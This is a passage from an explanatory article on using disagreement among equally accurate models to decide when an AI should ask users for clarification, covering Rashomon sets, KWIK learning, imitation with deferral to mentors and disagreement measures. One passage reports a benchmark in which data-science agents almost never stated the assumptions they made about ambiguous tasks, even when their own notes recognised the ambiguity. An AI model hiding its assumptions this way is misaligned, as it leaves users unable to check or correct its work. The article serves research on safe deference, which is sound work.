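# Using disagreement among equally accurate models to decide when an AI should ask for clarification

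## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Machine learning systems infer what people want from examples or instructions, which are usually incomplete. Several models can fit the same training data equally well and still behave differently on a case unlike any in that data. One proposal in AI safety research is that when equally good models disagree, the system should ask its user what they meant before it acts. The idea draws on older work in statistics about the multiplicity of good models, and on active learning, in which a machine learning system chooses the examples a person should label.

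### The tank story

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells the usual illustration, a story about tanks. In the story, the US army built a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. It did so well on so little data that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that every photograph of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of an American tank on a cloudy one. The network was sorting the pictures by brightness, which fit them as well as tank type did, so testing it on more photographs from the same collection could not have shown which rule it used. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that can detect that its training set has no Soviet tanks under cloud and then ask the user for clarification.

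The story is probably untrue. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of it from the early 1990s onward, with contradictory details and no primary source, and traces its likely origin to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin raised at an AI conference in the 1960s. Taylor and colleagues credit a 1992 text by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, but the Dreyfuses call the story a "legend", and their version is about woods with and without tanks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describes one better-documented case, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink because doctors had drawn ink around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but is not part of what people mean by "cancerous".

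Taylor and colleagues call the research problem inductive ambiguity identification. The goal is to find this sort of gap automatically, "querying the user only when necessary". Limiting the queries matters as much as finding the gaps, because a system that asked about every picture would never miss a gap but would be useless.

They took the name from Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, whose 2014 agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* set out research plans for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. A version of that agenda titled *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* uses the plainer heading "Ambiguity Identification" and treats the problem as part of value learning, the attempt to have an AI system learn human preferences from data. If a training set labels many observations of happy people as good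 and many of needlessly suffering people as bad, the simplest generalization may be that people value human-shaped things that mimic happy emotions. A system that learned this might start building cheerful animatronics. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want a system to find the dimensions its training set gives no information about, and to ask its operators about cases that resemble earlier training examples but differ along one of those dimensions. They also saw that most of these dimensions aren't worth asking about. People care whether the human-shaped things are human but not whether there is a breeze, though the training data may be equally uninformative about both.

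### Many good models, one blue square

*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes an object classifier whose training data contain only red squares and blue circles. Suppose the user has labelled the red squares "keep" and the blue circles "discard", and the classifier is then given a blue square. A rule based on shape would keep it and a rule based on colour would discard it, though both rules fit all the training data. The paper calls this task ambiguity, meaning that the training data don't specify the behaviour the user wants on every possible input. A label for the blue square would settle whether shape or colour matters.

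Shape and colour are completely correlated in the training data. The spurious feature is whichever one the user does not have in mind, so nothing in the data determines which it is.

Statisticians knew that different models can be equally accurate long before anyone proposed using their disagreement to decide when to ask for clarification. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, observed that a class of models often contains many different descriptions of the data with about the same minimum error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of thirty for a linear regression. Many of these subsets generally come within 1% of the best fit, and each implies a different answer about which variables matter. Breiman also trained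 a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He was criticizing the habit of drawing conclusions about how nature works from a fitted model. As Rudin (2025) explains the argument in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, when many different models are equally good, a modeller cannot determine which of them generated the data.

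The models in question form the near-optimal set, or Rashomon set. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define it with a reference model h₀ and a tolerance ε. A model h from the chosen class belongs to the set if

R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε,

where R is the share of training examples that a model gets wrong. They usually set ε above zero, because a model that does slightly worse in training may turn out to be the best one in use. Breiman had worried about conflicting explanations, whereas Marx and colleagues worry about conflicting predictions. They speak of predictive multiplicity when near-optimal models give different predictions for the same case, and they supply formal measures of how widespread it is.

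Their definition covers only conflicts on the training cases. The shape rule and the colour rule agree on every red square and every blue circle, and conflict only on the blue square, which the training set does not contain. A problem can therefore show no predictive multiplicity on its training data even though equally accurate models may disagree about the next input. A system that uses disagreement to decide when to ask has to compare its models on new cases.

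D'Amour and colleagues study that situation, which they call underspecification. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain, much as a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. They trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random parts of training. They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that ordinary evaluation does not cover. Models that had performed equally well in ordinary evaluation differed on these tests, sometimes widely. A request can also be underspecified, when its wording leaves open which of several behaviours the user wants.

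The surgical ink, however, is an example of what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure. Doctors may have drawn the ink using information that the image lacks, in which case the most accurate predictor on the training data has to use the ink. A predictor that ignored it would do worse, perhaps by more than ε, and would then fall outside the near-optimal set. The remaining models would all rely on ink and could easily agree about an unmarked cancer. Comparing near-optimal models is therefore most likely to work when the intended rule fits the data about as well as its rivals, as in the tank story. If a spurious rule fits better, the models may not disagree.

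### Why good models disagree

Equally accurate models can disagree for several reasons, most of which have nothing to do with what the user wants. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, traces the Rashomon effect to randomness in the process that generates the data, to finite samples, and to developers' choices, some of them arbitrary, such as the random seed. When labels express somebody's wishes, models may also disagree because the wishes are unclear or because different people have different ones. The blue square example can illustrate all five sources.

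Unclear intent is the only one of the five causes for which a clarifying question is the right response. The user has either shape or colour in mind, and the examples do not show which, but the user can answer with one word.

Models can also disagree because outcomes are noisy. Suppose the labels record whether each object survived a drop test, and blue squares survive about half the time. Different models will make different predictions, and nothing the user could say about their wishes would change the odds. This kind of disagreement is easy to confuse with unclear intent. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (Singh, Keane and Pakrashi, 2026) starts from the everyday sense of ambiguity, in which an item has more than one plausible interpretation. It then calls a prediction ambiguous when equivalent models disagree about it or about close neighbours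 of it, and recommends that models abstain or flag the case for human inspection. But its controlled test uses synthetic data in which the classes overlap to a known degree, so near-identical items carry different labels. A human reviewer might still help with those items, but a user could not resolve the disagreement by clarifying the task, because the task has only one interpretation.

Too little data or knowledge can also make the models disagree. For example, the user may have said plainly that squares stay, but the camera shows a square almost edge-on, an angle the training set barely covers. More training examples or a better photograph would help. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that the user may not know the missing fact either, so asking may not help.

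Accidents of training are harder to separate from unclear intent. Two networks with identical data and settings can differ on the blue square because they started from different seeds or saw the training examples in a different order. If the seed determines whether a network uses shape or colour, the disagreement reveals a real gap in the user's instructions. If the user has already said "shape" and the networks still differ, the disagreement is an engineering problem. Averaging over many models, which Breiman suggested as one possible fix, is then a better response than asking the user a question.

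The last source of disagreement among models is real differences between people. For example, one colleague may sort by shape and another by colour, each quite sure of their rule. Models trained on their pooled labels may reflect the split, but neither colleague has anything to clarify. Asking the current user reveals only that user's rule. The people concerned should decide whose rule applies.

Researchers on uncertainty traditionally recognize only two categories, noise ("aleatoric" uncertainty) and lack of knowledge ("epistemic" uncertainty). Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the division breaks down once a system can ask questions, because an underspecified request looks irreducible until a follow-up question reduces it. They treat underspecification as a source of its own and write the probability of an answer y in context x as

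P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | t) P(t | x) dt,

where t ranges over the tasks the user might have in mind. For the blue square there are two tasks, sorting by shape and sorting by colour. If they are equally likely, the probability of "keep" is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. In the drop test there is one known task with even odds, and the probability is ½ again.

Comparing models can, at least in principle, separate the two situations, which a single probability cannot do. A shape model gives the blue square a probability of 1 and a colour model gives it 0, while good models of the drop test should all agree on about ½. This advantage disappears if the comparison uses only final labels, because models with probabilities near ½ can give different labels by chance. The advantage may also be small in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite measurements across many methods in which estimates of noise and estimates of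 missing knowledge had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Even a perfect measure would not separate unclear intent from an accident of training, because either can make models confidently give opposite answers.

The decision to ask should depend on how much the near-optimal models disagree, not on how many there are. Kirchhof and colleagues describe how these two definitions of uncertainty conflict. When only the shape rule and the colour rule are left, uncertainty is close to minimal if measured by the number of remaining models and maximal if measured by their disagreement. A larger set can also have less disagreement. In the experiments of *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), reshuffling the training data and using dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) produced the largest near-optimal sets on tabular data,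 but the models in them made more consistent predictions than those from other configurations.

### From disagreement to a question

Methods that put the proposal into practice differ a great deal in their machinery but share four steps.

1. Obtain several models that fit what the system has seen so far. Developers can retrain with different seeds or on resampled data, keep a list of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out, or draw several answers from one language model.
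2. Compare the models' outputs on the new case.
3. Apply a threshold to the amount of disagreement.
4. Ask the user if the disagreement exceeds the threshold, and act otherwise.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the comparison with ten equally good models for university admissions. For an applicant called Mike, five models predict "accept" and five predict "reject". For Mary, whose grade average is 0.01 higher, all ten predict "accept". Checking Mary's file alone would show no disagreement, so Singh and colleagues also compare the models on slightly altered copies of each case. Designers can make the threshold as strict as they like, and some learning algorithms answer only when every remaining hypothesis agrees. Taylor and colleagues mention an alternative to using a set of rival models, which is to use a single probability distribution over the answers to all possible queries, though exact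 reasoning with one would be intractable.

What the AI learns also depends on how it asks. It can ask for a label ("Should I keep this one?") or ask about the user's intent ("Are you sorting by shape or by colour?"). If the user answers "keep" to the first question, that rules out the colour rule but leaves possible both the shape rule and the rule "keep everything except blue circles". Asking about intent can settle more at once, if the options offered include what the user means.

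The system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a question about something that was already clear, which takes some of the user's time and perhaps tries their patience. Noise, random seeds and other incidental factors can all cause false alarms. A missed ambiguity occurs when the system doesn't ask a question it should have asked, and this is harder to catch because nothing visible happens.

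The simplest way to miss an ambiguity is for all the models to make the same choice. Taylor and colleagues expect classifiers to find very simple boundaries, such as one based on brightness. If colour is easier to learn than shape, ten networks may all sort by colour and discard the blue square. Retraining with new seeds helps only if some seed leads a network to sort by shape.

Language models can have the same blind spot when they lack knowledge. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, so a model that has learned about only one of the films will show no disagreement. They call the full range of valid answers world ambiguity, and the part that a given model can produce model ambiguity. On a set of ambiguous factual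 questions, larger models covered more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the average number of valid answers per question. Tang and colleagues infer that the right response depends on what the particular model has learned, since it cannot act on an interpretation it lacks. This is reasonable advice about the model's options, but a user who meant the 1967 film will still get the wrong actor, and no clarifying question, from a model that has learned only about the 2016 one.

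An agent can also detect an ambiguity without acting on it. The benchmark *Ambig-DS* (2026) gives data-science agents tasks that leave an essential choice open, such as which column of a table to predict. In one condition, the agents could not ask questions, but they could still state their assumption in the final summary and invite a correction. No model did this in more than 4% of its answers, and even agents whose working notes mentioned the ambiguity almost never did.

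## Theory: what is guaranteed when a learner asks on disagreement

When a system misses an ambiguity, it gives no visible sign, so testing cannot show that it will always ask when it should. Learning theorists have instead proved that some idealized learners make no errors and ask a limited number of questions if they ask whenever their remaining hypotheses disagree. The proofs rest on strong assumptions about which hypotheses the learner considers and who answers its questions.

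### Asking where the remaining hypotheses disagree

Suppose a learner starts with a class H of hypotheses. The version space V contains every hypothesis in H that is consistent with all the labels so far. It is the strictest kind of near-optimal set, with a reference model that makes no errors and a tolerance of zero. The disagreement region contains the inputs on which at least two members of the version space differ:

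DIS(V) = {x : h(x) ≠ h′(x) for some h, h′ in V}.

For the shape rule and the colour rule, the region of disagreement consists of blue squares and red circles. If one of the two rules is correct, the learner can find out which only from labels inside this region. In disagreement-based active learning, the learner therefore asks for labels inside the region and infers the rest.

Finding the region can be hard when the version space is very large. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced query by committee in 1992, which uses a sample of hypotheses instead. It trains several models on the same labels and asks about the input on which they disagree most. Their paper analysed two simple problems, a number-guessing game with "higher" or "lower" as answers and a linear classifier. In both, the error fell exponentially with the number of queries, but only as an inverse power of the number of randomly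 chosen examples. Random examples help less because, once the models are fairly good, such examples usually fall where the models already agree.

For example, suppose the user keeps objects above a cut-off size, and sizes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the user has discarded an object of size 0.3 and kept one of size 0.7, the disagreement region is the interval between them. A learner that can choose its queries asks about 0.5 next and halves the interval. Ten such queries shrink an interval of length 1 to less than a thousandth. Narrowing it that far with randomly chosen objects would take roughly 2,000 labels.

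How much a learner saves depends on the problem. Hanneke's disagreement coefficient, introduced in 2007, measures how quickly the disagreement region shrinks as the learner closes in on the correct hypothesis h*. Let B(h*, r) be the set of hypotheses that differ from h* on at most a share r of inputs, and let P be the probability that a new input falls in a region. The coefficient is

θ = sup over r > 0 of P(DIS(B(h*, r))) / r.

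For the cut-off rule, B(h*, r) contains the cut-offs within r of the true one. These cut-offs disagree only about sizes within r of the true cut-off on either side, a region with probability 2r, so θ = 2. A learner that has located the cut-off to within 0.01 needs to ask about only 2% of new objects. In general, the number of queries needed to reach an error rate e grows roughly as θ × d × log(1/e), compared with d/e when the inputs to label are chosen at random. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

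The coefficient can also be unbounded. Suppose each hypothesis has the form "keep sizes between a and b", and the user wants to keep nothing. Every interval narrower than r is nearly correct, but these intervals can lie anywhere, so the disagreement region is the whole range of sizes however small r is. The ratio 1/r therefore grows without bound as r shrinks. A learner that allows for rare exceptions may have to ask about almost everything.

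Active learning has two further drawbacks as a safety method. A learner that picks the most ambiguous question it can find may ask a "weird" one and learn little from the answer, as jessicat (2016) points out in *Reliable prediction*. More seriously, most of the guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as those the learner could ask about. In Taylor and colleagues' tank example, this assumption fails if the Soviets learn about the classifier and disguise their tanks as American ones. The inputs then change because of the system itself, and the guarantees no longer apply.

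### Knows what it knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a framework, called KWIK after the title, that drops the assumption about the input distribution. A KWIK learner must handle whatever inputs it receives, but it may decline to predict.

1. The learner and the environment both know the hypothesis class H, a required accuracy a, and an acceptable probability of failure δ.
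2. The environment picks a target hypothesis h* from H, which the learner does not know. It may pick the least convenient one.
3. At each step the environment presents an input x, again perhaps the least convenient one.
4. The learner either predicts an output or returns the symbol ⊥, which stands for "I don't know".
5. A prediction must be within a of the correct value. A single worse prediction makes the whole run a failure.
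6. After ⊥, the learner observes the correct output, possibly with noise.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ, and the number of times the learner declines to answer (outputs ⊥) must stay below a fixed bound. Always declining would exceed that bound, and always guessing would generally make failure too likely.

With a finite class and no noise, a simple algorithm meets both conditions. It starts with V = H. For each input, it computes the prediction of every hypothesis in V. If the predictions all agree, it outputs that prediction. Otherwise, it asks for the true label y and removes from V every hypothesis that predicted something else.

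The target h* is in V at the start and agrees with every label, so the algorithm never deletes it. The algorithm predicts only when all hypotheses in V agree, and h* is one of them, so it never makes an error. It asks only when at least two hypotheses in V disagree, so the label eliminates at least one of them. Since h* always remains, the algorithm makes at most |H| − 1 queries.

With eight hypotheses, the learner asks at most seven queries. It needs all seven when each answer eliminates only one hypothesis. Suppose the user wants to discard exactly one of eight objects, and each hypothesis names a different one. If the seven objects the user wants to keep arrive first, the learner asks about each and hears "keep" every time. If each input split the remaining hypotheses evenly, three queries would be enough.

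A learner that follows the majority of the remaining hypotheses asks nothing in advance and makes at most three mistakes, provided it learns the correct label after each one. Each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so their number falls from eight to at most four, then two, then one. Three mistakes may well be better than seven interruptions when the task is sorting squares, but not when one of the mistakes could destroy something valuable.

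For some classes of rules, a learner that must never be wrong can need an enormous number of queries. Li and colleagues note that any KWIK learner can become a majority-style learner with the same bound by guessing instead of returning ⊥. The reverse doesn't hold. One example is the class of rules that require several yes-or-no features to be present together, such as "red and square and small". With n features to choose from, a learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) queries. For 40 features, that is 41 mistakes against about a million queries.

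The learner can often answer correctly before it has identified the target. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent travels through a network in which the cost of each link is a weighted sum of three known features, with unknown weights. It has seen that a link with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and that one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1. A link with [0, 1, 1] must then cost 2, since that vector is the difference between the other two. Infinitely many sets of weights remain possible, but they all give this link the same cost. They disagree about [0, 0, 1], so a KWIK learner reports that it doesn't know. An ordinary regression might choose the weights [1, 1, 1], which fit the data perfectly, and the agent would then avoid the lowest-cost route forever. For linear rules with d features and no noise, d queries are enough.

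Noise makes learning more expensive, though it need not cause endless questions. To learn the probability that a coin lands heads, Li and colleagues' algorithm returns ⊥ until it has seen

(1 / 2a²) × ln(2/δ)

tosses. For an accuracy of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to 185. After that, the learner predicts a probability such as one half and stops asking. In the drop test from the previous section, where blue squares survive half the time, it would likewise learn the odds and then leave the user alone. But those 185 queries would still be false alarms if their purpose was to find out what the user wants. A KWIK learner asks about anything it can't yet predict, whether or not the gap has to do with intent.

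### From labels to actions

A wrong label can be corrected later, but an action may change which situations the learner faces next. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a learner that imitates a human demonstrator in an environment that never restarts. The learner assigns a probability to each of many models of the demonstrator and updates these probabilities as it watches. It considers a set of leading models. A model is in the set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more probable models, where α is a small number the designer picks.

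For each possible action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. It takes the action with that probability. These minimum values usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator hands control to the demonstrator with the probability that is left over:

q = 1 − Σₐ minₘ m(a),

where m ranges over the leading models and a over the actions. If there are two leading models and the choice is between "keep" and "discard", the rule has the following results.

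| Situation | Model 1: chance of "keep" | Model 2: chance of "keep" | Chance of acting alone | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The models hold opposite rules | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The models partly disagree | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Both expect the demonstrator to vary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The rule compares the models' probabilities and not just their final labels, so the learner asks about the blue square but not about a choice to which both models give roughly even odds.

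Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks less and less often. If w is the prior probability of the correct demonstrator model and |A| is the number of actions, then over an infinite run

E[Σₜ qₜ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

Because the sum is finite, the chance of asking tends to zero, although the imitator may still ask infinitely often. The correct model stays among the leading models throughout the run with probability at least 1 − α/w. If it does, the imitator's action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's. Events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator also stay unlikely under the imitator, provided that the environment responds to both in the same way. This last guarantee is much weaker than the demonstrator's own record, because the bound on a bad event's probability shrinks only about as fast as a power of a logarithm.

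In the paper's toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator considers 3¹², or about 531,000, models of her choices. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. Only about three-eighths of the steps involved a client's request, so it asked for help on roughly 4% of requests. If all the models have equal prior probability, the theorem's bound for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, far more than the number of steps. The theorem guarantees that asking eventually becomes rare, but only the simulation showed this happening within a useful time.

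All of these learners ask when models disagree. The learner in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead asks a mentor when the current input is far from every input it has asked about before. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding an irreparable error, and the product of these payoffs is the chance of getting through the whole run safely. Regret is the mentor's chance of a safe run minus the learner's.

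The first result is an impossibility result. If the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, which means that in the worst case the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections and gives each its own correct action, so that asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. A learner that rarely asks will make no queries in most sections and will have to guess there.

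Guarantees become possible with two assumptions. One is local generalization, which means that advice from one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one. If the mentor's action for input x′ is used for input x instead, the payoff changes by at most L times the distance between them, for some constant L. The other is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too complex. The class must have a finite VC dimension d, with inputs that are not too concentrated, or a finite Littlestone dimension d, a related measure for inputs that an adversary chooses in sequence. The learner mostly follows a standard prediction algorithm. It asks when no earlier query with the same recommended action is close enough, and it also asks at random now and then. For inputs with n dimensions,

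expected regret is at most of order (dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T,

expected queries are at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ).

D is the largest distance between two inputs. σ measures how spread out the inputs are and does not appear in the bounds for the adversarial case. The total probability of an avoidable catastrophe and the share of steps with a query therefore both go to zero as the planned run gets longer.

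*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward while their actions permanently change the world. Some earlier definitions of regret compared the agent's policy with a better one only from the agent's current state, so an agent could have zero regret even after causing irreversible damage. Here the mentor and the agent start in the same state and follow their own paths, so regret includes the loss from ending up in worse states. The assumptions are much the same, except that local generalization now applies to how actions lead to new states. Regret and the number of queries both grow no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from factors that depend on L, d and the spread of the states, and a logarithmic factor for regret.

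That grows only slightly more slowly than T when n is large. With ten dimensions, the exponent is 21/22. Ignoring all other factors, a run of a million steps would allow about 530,000 queries with ten dimensions and about 32,000 with one. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, because it has to measure the distance between situations perfectly and part of it takes a great deal of computation.

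Distance and disagreement also fail in different ways. Ten networks that all sort tanks by brightness will agree on a Soviet tank under cloud, but a good distance measure could still flag the picture as unfamiliar. It might also flag a picture only because there is a breeze, and then the question would be a false alarm. Local generalization in effect assumes that somebody has already found a way to describe situations so that distance tracks what matters, which is a lot to assume for a learner that doesn't know which features the user cares about.

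In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make an agent similarly cautious through its own estimate of future reward. The agent considers very large losses possible, although the true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. Long experience of good rewards teaches it that familiar behaviour is safe. In a new kind of situation, that experience can't rule out the models that predict disaster, so the agent's estimate drops. When the estimate falls to −1 or below, the agent hands control to a mentor. It also hands over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t.

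The agent performs about as well as its best mentor at all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. When it acts on its own plans, it also never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event that no mentor has caused before. This is more a guarantee of safety than of doing what the user intends. The agent calls on a mentor because something unprecedented might be terrible, so it may not ask what the user wants if every interpretation looks harmless. The design also builds on AIXI, an idealized agent that no computer can run, and practical approximations have yet to be developed.

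### When the right hypothesis is missing

All of these results depend on realizability, the assumption that the correct hypothesis is among those the learner considers. The correct hypothesis is the target rule for Li and colleagues, the demonstrator's policy for Cohen and colleagues, the mentor's policy for Plaut and colleagues, and the true environment for Ebtekar and Cohen. This dependence is the theory's most serious weakness as an argument for asking on disagreement, because the learner may get no warning when the assumption is false.

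Suppose the user keeps squares unless they are scratched, but the learner considers only the shape rule and the colour rule. It asks about an unscratched blue square, is told "keep", and deletes the colour rule. With only one hypothesis left, there can be no disagreement, so the learner keeps every later scratched square without asking. The enumeration algorithm can discover that a hypothesis is missing only when a label contradicts everything left in the version space. Because it receives labels only when it asks, and asks only on disagreement, it never gets the label that would expose the error. Occasional random questions would eventually provide that label, though perhaps only after the learner had wrongly kept some scratched squares.

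The obvious remedy is to start with a larger class, but the learner then asks more questions. In the finite noiseless case, doubling the number of hypotheses roughly doubles the number of queries in the worst case. Cohen and colleagues' class can in principle include every program that runs in linear time, which makes it much more likely to contain a good model of the demonstrator. But spreading the prior over more models lowers w, the prior probability of the correct model, and α has to be smaller than w. The bound on queries then grows roughly as 1/w⁴, so halving w multiplies the bound by about sixteen. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that realizability is often infeasible, since no computational model will match a real person exactly. They suggest that a close approximation might be good enough, but they have not proved it.

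Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, study a version of KWIK in which the best available hypothesis may be somewhat wrong and the learner has to be accurate only up to a corresponding error. They found that learning can be substantially slower than in the standard framework, even for simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels needed may be exponential in the number of dimensions even when the hypotheses are linear. Without noise or approximation error, the same kind of class needs only one label per dimension. With a few dozen dimensions, giving up the assumption that one hypothesis is exactly right could therefore increase the number of labels needed from a few dozen to more than people could provide.

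Computation is another obstacle. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues wrote that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few dimensions. Progress since then has mostly been on neighbouring problems. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that works without realizability and uses at most about log |H| times the smallest possible number of queries. For a million hypotheses, this factor is about 14, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants. The paper also proves that avoiding the factor is NP-hard, even when a perfect hypothesis exists, so probably no efficient algorithm can do much better in general.

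This is a real advance in reducing how often a learner must ask, but it guarantees only a low error rate on inputs from a fixed distribution. KWIK guarantees no errors on inputs that arrive in any order, which made it attractive for safety. The work on imitation and mentors handles much richer classes than the KWIK algorithms of 2008, including infinite ones, but it requires stronger assumptions about similarity, gives bounds too large to be useful, or needs heavy computation. None of this work provides an efficient learner that makes no critical errors, considers a rich class, and still works when the class doesn't contain the true model.

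### Ambiguity without a list of hypotheses

A learner could also replace separate hypotheses with the single joint distribution over all possible answers that Taylor and colleagues mention. It would then be uncertain only about how the user would answer, not about which hypothesis is correct.

The joint distribution contains information that separate probabilities lack. Suppose the user is equally likely to be sorting by shape or by colour, and the learner considers a blue square and a red circle. Each has a 50% chance of being kept, but the user will keep exactly one of them, so one answer settles both. In the drop test, each of two blue squares has a 50% chance of surviving, and once the odds are known, learning the fate of one doesn't help predict the other. A learner could therefore prioritise questions whose answers would change many of its other predictions. This would separate unclear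 intent from pure noise without naming shape or colour as a hypothesis, although ignorance about a plain fact could produce the same pattern as unclear intent.

Taylor and colleagues think such a learner might need only a weaker assumption than realizability, namely that the distribution contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it is a mixture of a good distribution and some others. They offer this as a possibility for research and do not prove it. A guarantee would also have to cover whatever approximation a practical learner used.

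Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible labels for each input. It can ensure that the set contains the correct label about 95% of the time, and the system could ask for clarification when the set has several labels. This works without any hypothesis about what the user means, but it assumes that the order of the examples carries no information, which is false when the system's own behaviour changes what it sees. An error rate of 5% is also too high if a single error could be disastrous.

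### Neural networks and unsure people

The theorems guarantee little about neural networks. The version space of a large network contains every setting of its weights that fits the data, which is far too many to list or compare. Ordinary training finds one of these settings, and an ensemble contains a few, which are not a fair sample because training favours some solutions over others. Ten networks can therefore agree on a prediction even if the whole version space does not, so the proof that a prediction made without asking is correct doesn't apply. Researchers have responded by deliberately training networks to disagree, but this experimental method has no comparable guarantee.

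A network of fixed size has a finite VC dimension, as Plaut and colleagues' theorems require, but this helps little. The dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, and it multiplies the bound on queries, so the bound is very large for a modern network with billions of weights. Even with ten-dimensional inputs and a VC dimension of only 10, their later bound falls below one query per step only after about 10²² steps, if the constants equal 1.

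The theorems also assume that the person knows the answer. In the noiseless case, a single mistaken reply permanently deletes the correct hypothesis, and the learner may then settle confidently on a wrong one. A reply such as "I'm not sure" or "it depends" deletes nothing, so the limit of |H| − 1 queries no longer holds. The KWIK algorithms for noisy answers average over many independent observations, but people asked to judge the same blue square 185 times will probably repeat their first answer, which doesn't make it more reliable.

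Plaut and colleagues' mentor has a fixed policy and always names an action. Cohen and colleagues allow a demonstrator who behaves randomly, but their imitator learns to reproduce the randomness. If a user can't decide between shape and colour and chooses differently each time, the imitator will learn to treat the choice as random and stop asking, even though the user is still undecided.

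## Measurements on real datasets: how much near-optimal models disagree, and why

Researchers have to measure how often the near-optimal models for an ordinary dataset disagree, because theory does not predict it. They can use the amount of disagreement to estimate how many questions a system would ask under the proposal, and its cause to estimate how many of those questions a user could usefully answer.

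### Measures of disagreement

Marx and colleagues introduced the two most common measures. Both start from a reference model h₀ and a near-optimal set S. For n cases x₁, …, xₙ, the ambiguity score is

α = (1/n) Σᵢ (max over h in S of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]),

and the discrepancy is

δ = max over h in S of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one rival model's prediction differs from the reference model's. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced the reference model with one rival.

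Suppose a reference model and three near-optimal rivals are compared on ten cases. Rival A differs from the reference model on cases 1 and 2, rival B on cases 2 and 3, and rival C on case 3 only. Three of the ten cases have at least one rival that differs from the reference model, so the ambiguity score is 30%. No rival differs on more than two cases, so the discrepancy is 20%. Adding a hundred copies of C would raise the number of rivals from 3 to 103 but leave both scores unchanged, so counting near-optimal models does not measure disagreement.

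If a system asks whenever any near-optimal model contradicts the one it uses, the ambiguity score is the share of cases on which it will ask. To ask less often, the system could ask only when the models are closely split. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) measures the split with a conflict ratio, the share of models on the minority side, which runs from 0 to 0.5. Adding copies of a model does change this ratio. On case 3 of the example, the reference model and A oppose B and C, so the ratio is 0.5. With the hundred extra copies of C, the split is 102 to 2 and the ratio falls to about 0.02. Whether a case crosses a threshold on the conflict ratio therefore depends on which models the developer happened to train, and how many of each kind.

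All of these measures use final labels, which can exaggerate disagreement. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, give the example of two models that assign a label probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51. The models almost agree, yet they predict different labels. Rashomon Capacity compares the probabilities instead:

m(x) = 2^C, where C = max over w, min over q, of Σₕ w(h) × D(h(x) ‖ q).

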